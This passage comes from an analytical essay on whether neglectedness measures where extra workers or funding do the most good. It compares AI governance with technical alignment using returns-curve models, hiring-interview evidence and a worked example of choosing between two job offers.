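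One sign that governance had become less neglected would be a committee receiving competing drafts of the same clause on catastrophic risk before its first hearing. Another would be legislators asking about loss of control without a specialist having arranged the meeting. Governments would employ permanent inspectors and keep those jobs after an election, and each policy that Green-Lowe calls orphaned would have someone working out its details. More AI lobbyists or a more worried public would not be evidence of any of these changes.

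Funders could check most of these signs every year at little cost, and 2027 would be a good year to start. Anthropic's staff will be free to give away most of their shares that spring, and a record of what went unfunded before then would make it much easier to tell whether their donations had filled the gaps.

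## When does neglectedness mislead about where help is worth most?

If few people work on a problem, one more can often do a lot of good, but there are exceptions. People who know the field well may have stayed out because little can be done there. The field may be too small to achieve much, or it may have too few of one kind of worker and plenty of another. Or it may look small only because somebody defined it narrowly.

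### Fields that are small for a good reason

The case for joining small fields assumes that people take the best opportunities first. In the discussion under *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' use of neglectedness, its author pointed out that people sensible enough to choose the best problems within a field should also be sensible enough to choose the best field. A crowd would then be a sign that a field is worth joining.

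A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value is I × k/R. Suppose a newcomer can judge only part of I × k, and call that part m. The rest, u, covers things that other people may know and the newcomer doesn't, such as a failed experiment that nobody published or a hostile committee chair. Then

marginal value = (m + u)/R

If everyone else chose their field without regard to u, the newcomer can treat u as zero on average and prefer the smaller field. But if everyone else knows u and wants what the newcomer wants, they will move to wherever they can do more good until (m + u)/R is the same in every field. The newcomer would then do as much good in a field of 500 people as in a field of 600, and an empty field would be one where work achieves nothing.

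Real people are somewhere in between. One way to model this is to assume that I × k tends to rise in proportion to R^β, where R is the field's size. β is 0 if a field's size is no guide to its worth, and 1 if everyone is well informed and shares the newcomer's aims. Marginal value then varies with R^(β − 1). If one field is ten times larger than another, an extra person in the smaller field is worth 10 times as much as one in the larger when β is 0, about 3 times as much when β is 0.5, and the same when β is 1.

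There is some evidence that β is often well below 1. *Against neglectedness* checked a list of 76 British animal charities and found four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider the area's most important near-term problem. One reader replied that people choose more carefully within a field than between fields. If so, the number of people working on each problem within alignment is better evidence of that problem's worth than the split between alignment and governance is of each field's worth.

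AI companies fit the model's assumptions only in part. They know a great deal about alignment, and they lose customers when an AI system ignores instructions. If they haven't explored some way of making AI systems more obedient, it is probably unpromising. But they would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have less reason to fund work that only makes one less likely. A shortage of that work is therefore weak evidence that it is unpromising. Many companies also oppose the aims of governance work, so their unwillingness to fund it hardly suggests that it would fail.

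Governments want to keep their citizens alive, but most officials probably know little about catastrophic risk. Even a well-informed government would spend too little on both fields, because it gets only part of the benefit of a safety measure that also protects people in other countries. But legislators know which bills can pass, so if none of them will sponsor a proposal, a newcomer has reason to doubt that it can pass.

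The argument is strongest for philanthropists who specialise in catastrophic risk, because they share the newcomer's aims and study both fields full time. One such grantmaker, quoted earlier, reported years of difficulty finding good governance grants, which makes low spending on governance look less like an oversight. But there are few such funders, so a small charity may never have had anyone look at it closely, unlike a company whose share price reflects the judgement of many analysts.

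It therefore helps to ask why a field is small. American tax law discourages gifts to groups that lobby without limit, for reasons unrelated to how much good they do. A donor who doesn't need the tax deduction can treat their lack of funding as an opportunity. Few engineers work on verifying treaties partly because few politicians want a treaty, and this lack of political interest also makes the work less likely to succeed.

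### Fields that are too small

The animal welfare researcher saulius looked into baitfish and rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first saw it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on either. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) describes the disadvantages that saulius saw later. There was no earlier research to build on, a new organisation would have only beginners and no mentors, and potential supporters had never heard of the problem.

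Start-up costs like these make returns increase at first. Returns diminish later, once people have taken the best opportunities, so progress follows an S-shaped curve. One such curve is

p(R) = R²/(R² + K²)

where K is the number of people needed to solve half the problem. The gain from one more person is the slope:

dp/dR = 2RK²/(R² + K²)²

With K = 1,000, this gives the following results.

| People in the field | Share of the problem solved | Gain from one more person |
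|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.020 points |
| 500 | 20% | 0.064 points |
| 600 | 26% | 0.065 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.050 points |
| 2,000 | 80% | 0.016 points |

An extra person in the field of 500 is worth about 3.3 times as much as one in the field of 100. With logarithmic returns, the person in the smaller field would be worth five times as much. On this curve, the value of an extra person rises until the field has K/√3 people, or about 577, and then falls. McAleese's totals for governance and technical safety are on either side of that peak, so an extra person would be worth almost the same in both.

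The result depends on K, which nobody knows. If K were 100, an extra person would be worth 34 times as much in the field of 100 people as in the field of 500.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* defends the three factors (importance, tractability and neglectedness) by correctly pointing out that the formula works for any curve. With K = 1,000, the field of 100 scores 5 times as high on neglectedness, but the field of 500 scores 16 times as high on tractability, R × dp/dR, and multiplying the two gives the right answer. When people call a field neglected, they usually make the mistake of assuming that both fields are equally tractable and comparing only their sizes.

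A large funder can also pay to get a field past its slow start. A reader of saulius's post suggested judging a field by what an investment of a given size would achieve, not by the effect of the next dollar. On the curve above, adding 400 people to the field of 100 solves another 19% of its problem, and adding 400 to the field of 500 solves another 25%, so the larger field's advantage falls from a factor of 3.3 to 1.3. Spreading 1,000 people evenly across ten equally important fields would achieve about a fifth as much as putting them all in one.

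Economies of scale are the most familiar of several things that could produce such a curve in alignment or governance. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that an organisation's fifth employee can easily add more than its fourth. A larger staff can include specialists, and tasks that don't grow with the organisation, such as registration and fundraising drives, take up a smaller share of everyone's time. Similarly, once an alignment group has built software for running experiments, every later researcher can use it.

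Institutions may need a minimum number of people. *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* suggests that universities may start offering courses on a subject only once it passes some threshold, and that those courses then train more people for the field.

Political influence can have a threshold too. A bill needs a majority, so supporters may achieve little until they are close to having one. Donny Feng gives legislation as an example of work that takes a lot of resources before it brings any benefit. Feng adds that safety laws may become more effective as more places adopt them. A company can move away from one strict state more easily than from twenty.

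Reputation works similarly. 80,000 Hours thinks the second 1% of a university's students are easier to persuade to support an unusual idea than the first 1%, because by then the idea seems more normal. The same may be true of legislators and extinction risk.

The evidence for this is mostly argument and example, not measurement. 80,000 Hours' main example is Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The group had only five staff when its membership doubled in a year, and its cost per new member was falling.

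Whether the AI fields are still on the early part of the curve is a matter of judgement. In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill, a philosopher, thought that work on AI risk was already past the early period when people are still finding out how they can contribute. He saw this as a reason to continue with it instead of starting on another problem. A reader of saulius's post disagreed in 2021, arguing that nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI, so research papers could only inform other research papers. That objection is out of date now that researchers can study how advanced models misbehave.

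Both fields as a whole are probably past the stage of increasing returns, which 80,000 Hours expects mainly below about 100 people. Some niches may not be, such as treaty verification, with perhaps 40 people. Many organisations are also small. McAleese's 500 governance workers are spread over 49 organisations, about ten people each, so expanding an existing organisation may do more good than founding another.

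Returns could also fail to diminish in what *Against neglectedness* calls "clustered value problems", which yield almost all their benefit when somebody finishes the last piece. A vaccine is one example, and alignment may be another if an almost aligned AI system is still deadly. If the problem needs a fixed amount of work and somebody is sure to finish it, an hour of early work is worth the same as an hour of late work.

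But nobody knows how much work alignment needs, so Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns still applies. An all-or-nothing problem can therefore have diminishing returns in expectation.

### People are not interchangeable

In a headcount, an experienced research director and a recent graduate each count as one person. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few unusual people solve most problems, and that we should assess a particular person in a particular field. Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes personal fit, which can make one field up to 100 times better than another for a given person. If fit matters that much, a 20% difference in headcount is almost irrelevant to an individual.

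Neglectedness can also mislead when a field has plenty of one resource and little of another. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications* gives an example with invented figures in which malaria work has 100 units of money and 10 of labour, and climate work has 30 of each. If output depends on the square root of the product of money and labour, another unit of labour adds 158 units of output in malaria work and 50 in climate work, even though malaria work has nearly twice the total resources.

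The same reasoning applies to senior and junior staff. Let M be the number of people who can supervise others and J the number who can't, and suppose that progress in each field is k times the logarithm of √(M × J). An extra supervisor then adds about k/(2M), and an extra junior adds about k/(2J). To use invented numbers, if technical safety had 60 supervisors among its 600 people and governance had 100 among its 500, an extra supervisor would be worth 1.7 times as much in technical safety (100/60), while an extra junior would be worth 1.35 times as much in governance (540/400). The field where one more person helps most can therefore depend on whether that person can supervise others.

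The best recent evidence on which people are scarce comes from John Teichman's interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, for a MATS report on the talent that AI safety organisations need. Many capable juniors were entering the field, but technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality falls, so organisations mostly hired people who needed little supervision. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Like the shortage of supervisors, these limits can keep a field small regardless of its value.

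AI tools seem to be making the shortage of senior staff worse. Interviewees told Teichman that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, but most technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years.

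Those forecasts may be unreliable. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, an earlier MATS report based on 31 interviews, described many of the same roles in 2024. When a reader asked how well that report had held up, Teichman said nobody had formally checked.

Governance mainly lacked people who had both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know how a regulator makes a rule or how Congress differs from a federal agency, and Teichman found that they couldn't learn this from reading alone. The report covers fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so it isn't a firm basis for deciding which field has the worse shortage.

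*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 study, suggests that some of the scarcity comes from how organisations hire. It draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

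Employers had reasons for caution. At one organisation, several candidates with impressive CVs did badly in work trials. But three organisations admitted they struggled to judge experience from outside the field, and some interview questions tested whether candidates had attended the right events. A commenter with over 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid to fit in. If that view is common, the field is turning away the kind of experience that Teichman's governance interviewees wanted. The study probably overstates the problem, because many of the professionals came forward after reading the researchers' first article on hiring.

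These findings lower the value of one more ordinary applicant in either field. If the twentieth candidate for a job is nearly as good as the first, whoever gets it adds only the difference between them. The number of people in a field doesn't show how large that difference is. *Against neglectedness* points out that a newcomer is harder to replace in a field with a third of the people it needs than in one with half, even if the first field has more people.

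Money cannot quickly fix a shortage of experienced people because, as Feng notes, funds can move between fields quickly while skills take years to develop. Hiring a research director from another safety group only moves the shortage to that group. Someone who brings management experience from outside the field, or a donor who pays a senior researcher to train others, adds to the supply of experienced people.

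### One engineer in four fields

An engineer builds a device that treaty inspectors could use to check whether a data centre is training a model. The engineer could be counted among the roughly 1,100 people in AI safety, the 600 in technical safety, the 500 in governance, or the about 40 verification specialists. The neglectedness term, 1/R, is 27 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, although the engineer does the same work in every case.

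By the earlier test for niches, an extra verification specialist is worth more than the average recruit only if verification accounts for more than 3.6% (40 out of 1,100) of the field's importance times tractability. The engineer is not 27 times as valuable just because the field is about 27 times the size of verification.

In the extreme case, an analyst can define a project that nobody is working on, such as verifying AI treaties in Antarctica. R is then zero, so 1/R is infinite. *Against neglectedness* objects that tractability is undefined there too, because no percentage increase on zero produces one person. A defender replied under the essay that people could measure the increase in absolute terms instead. That works, but they would have to estimate what the first person would achieve, and neglectedness wouldn't help them do so.

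The opposite mistake is to dismiss a good project because it belongs to a crowded field. *Against neglectedness* describes people often rejecting climate change simply because it was "not very neglected". Someone could reject AI governance in the same way after learning how many lobbyists work on AI, even though few of them work on catastrophic risk. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that ranking problems doesn't help much without also ranking their solutions.

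Comparing what a field receives with what it ought to receive has the same weakness. *Everything is neglected* points out that when total giving is fixed, nearly every cause gets less than it should, and suggests comparing a cause with the others a donor is considering.

A reasonable boundary puts two people in the same field if one's work makes the other's less necessary. Two teams writing the same reporting clause belong together, even if one is in a think tank and the other in a ministry. An inspection engineer and a treaty negotiator belong in different fields because each makes the other's work more useful. Boundaries drawn this way often wouldn't match the division between alignment and governance, and there is little evidence on who duplicates whose work.

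### A first sort

Despite these problems, neglectedness is useful because it is much easier to estimate than what the next researcher would discover. Anyone can count the staff of a few dozen organisations in a week. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* adds that people rarely know the whole returns curve, so often the best they can do is estimate the returns at a field's present size, partly by intuition.

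How useful a headcount is depends on how much the two fields differ in size. Suppose an analyst thinks that importance times tractability is equal for both fields, but each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three (one standard deviation). The table gives the chance that an extra person would do more good in the smaller field, assuming logarithmic returns. The last column allows for informed actors by setting β at 0.5.

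| Larger field ÷ smaller field | If size reveals nothing else | If others are partly informed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% | 52% |
| 10 | 93% | 77% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 93% |

If one field has a hundred times as many people as another, that is good evidence that help is worth more in the smaller field, even if people had sensible reasons for joining the larger one. When the ratio is only 1.2, as it is between governance and technical safety, headcount is barely better than chance at showing where help is worth most.

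Neglectedness is therefore most useful for choosing which of many problems to look at more closely. A direct estimate of where help is worth most is better when the fields differ by less than about a factor of ten, or when one of them may be too small to function. It is also better when someone has unusual skills or is considering a particular job or grant.

A direct estimate compares what would happen with and without the extra person. Suppose a former legislative aide with some technical training has two job offers. In the governance job, a safety clause would have an 8% chance of becoming law if the employer hired its second choice, and a 10% chance if it hired the aide. If the clause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the aide would lower the expected risk by 0.002 points. In the alignment job, the aide would raise a project's chance of success from 20% to 20.5%.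 If success would lower the risk by 0.2 points, the aide would lower the expected risk by 0.001 points.

The governance job is twice as good on these guesses, and the calculation doesn't use the size of either field. If the alignment team's second-choice candidate would have had only a 19% chance of success, the aide would contribute 0.003 points there, and alignment would be the better choice. Employers often know how strong their second-choice candidate was, so a candidate with two offers should ask each employer.
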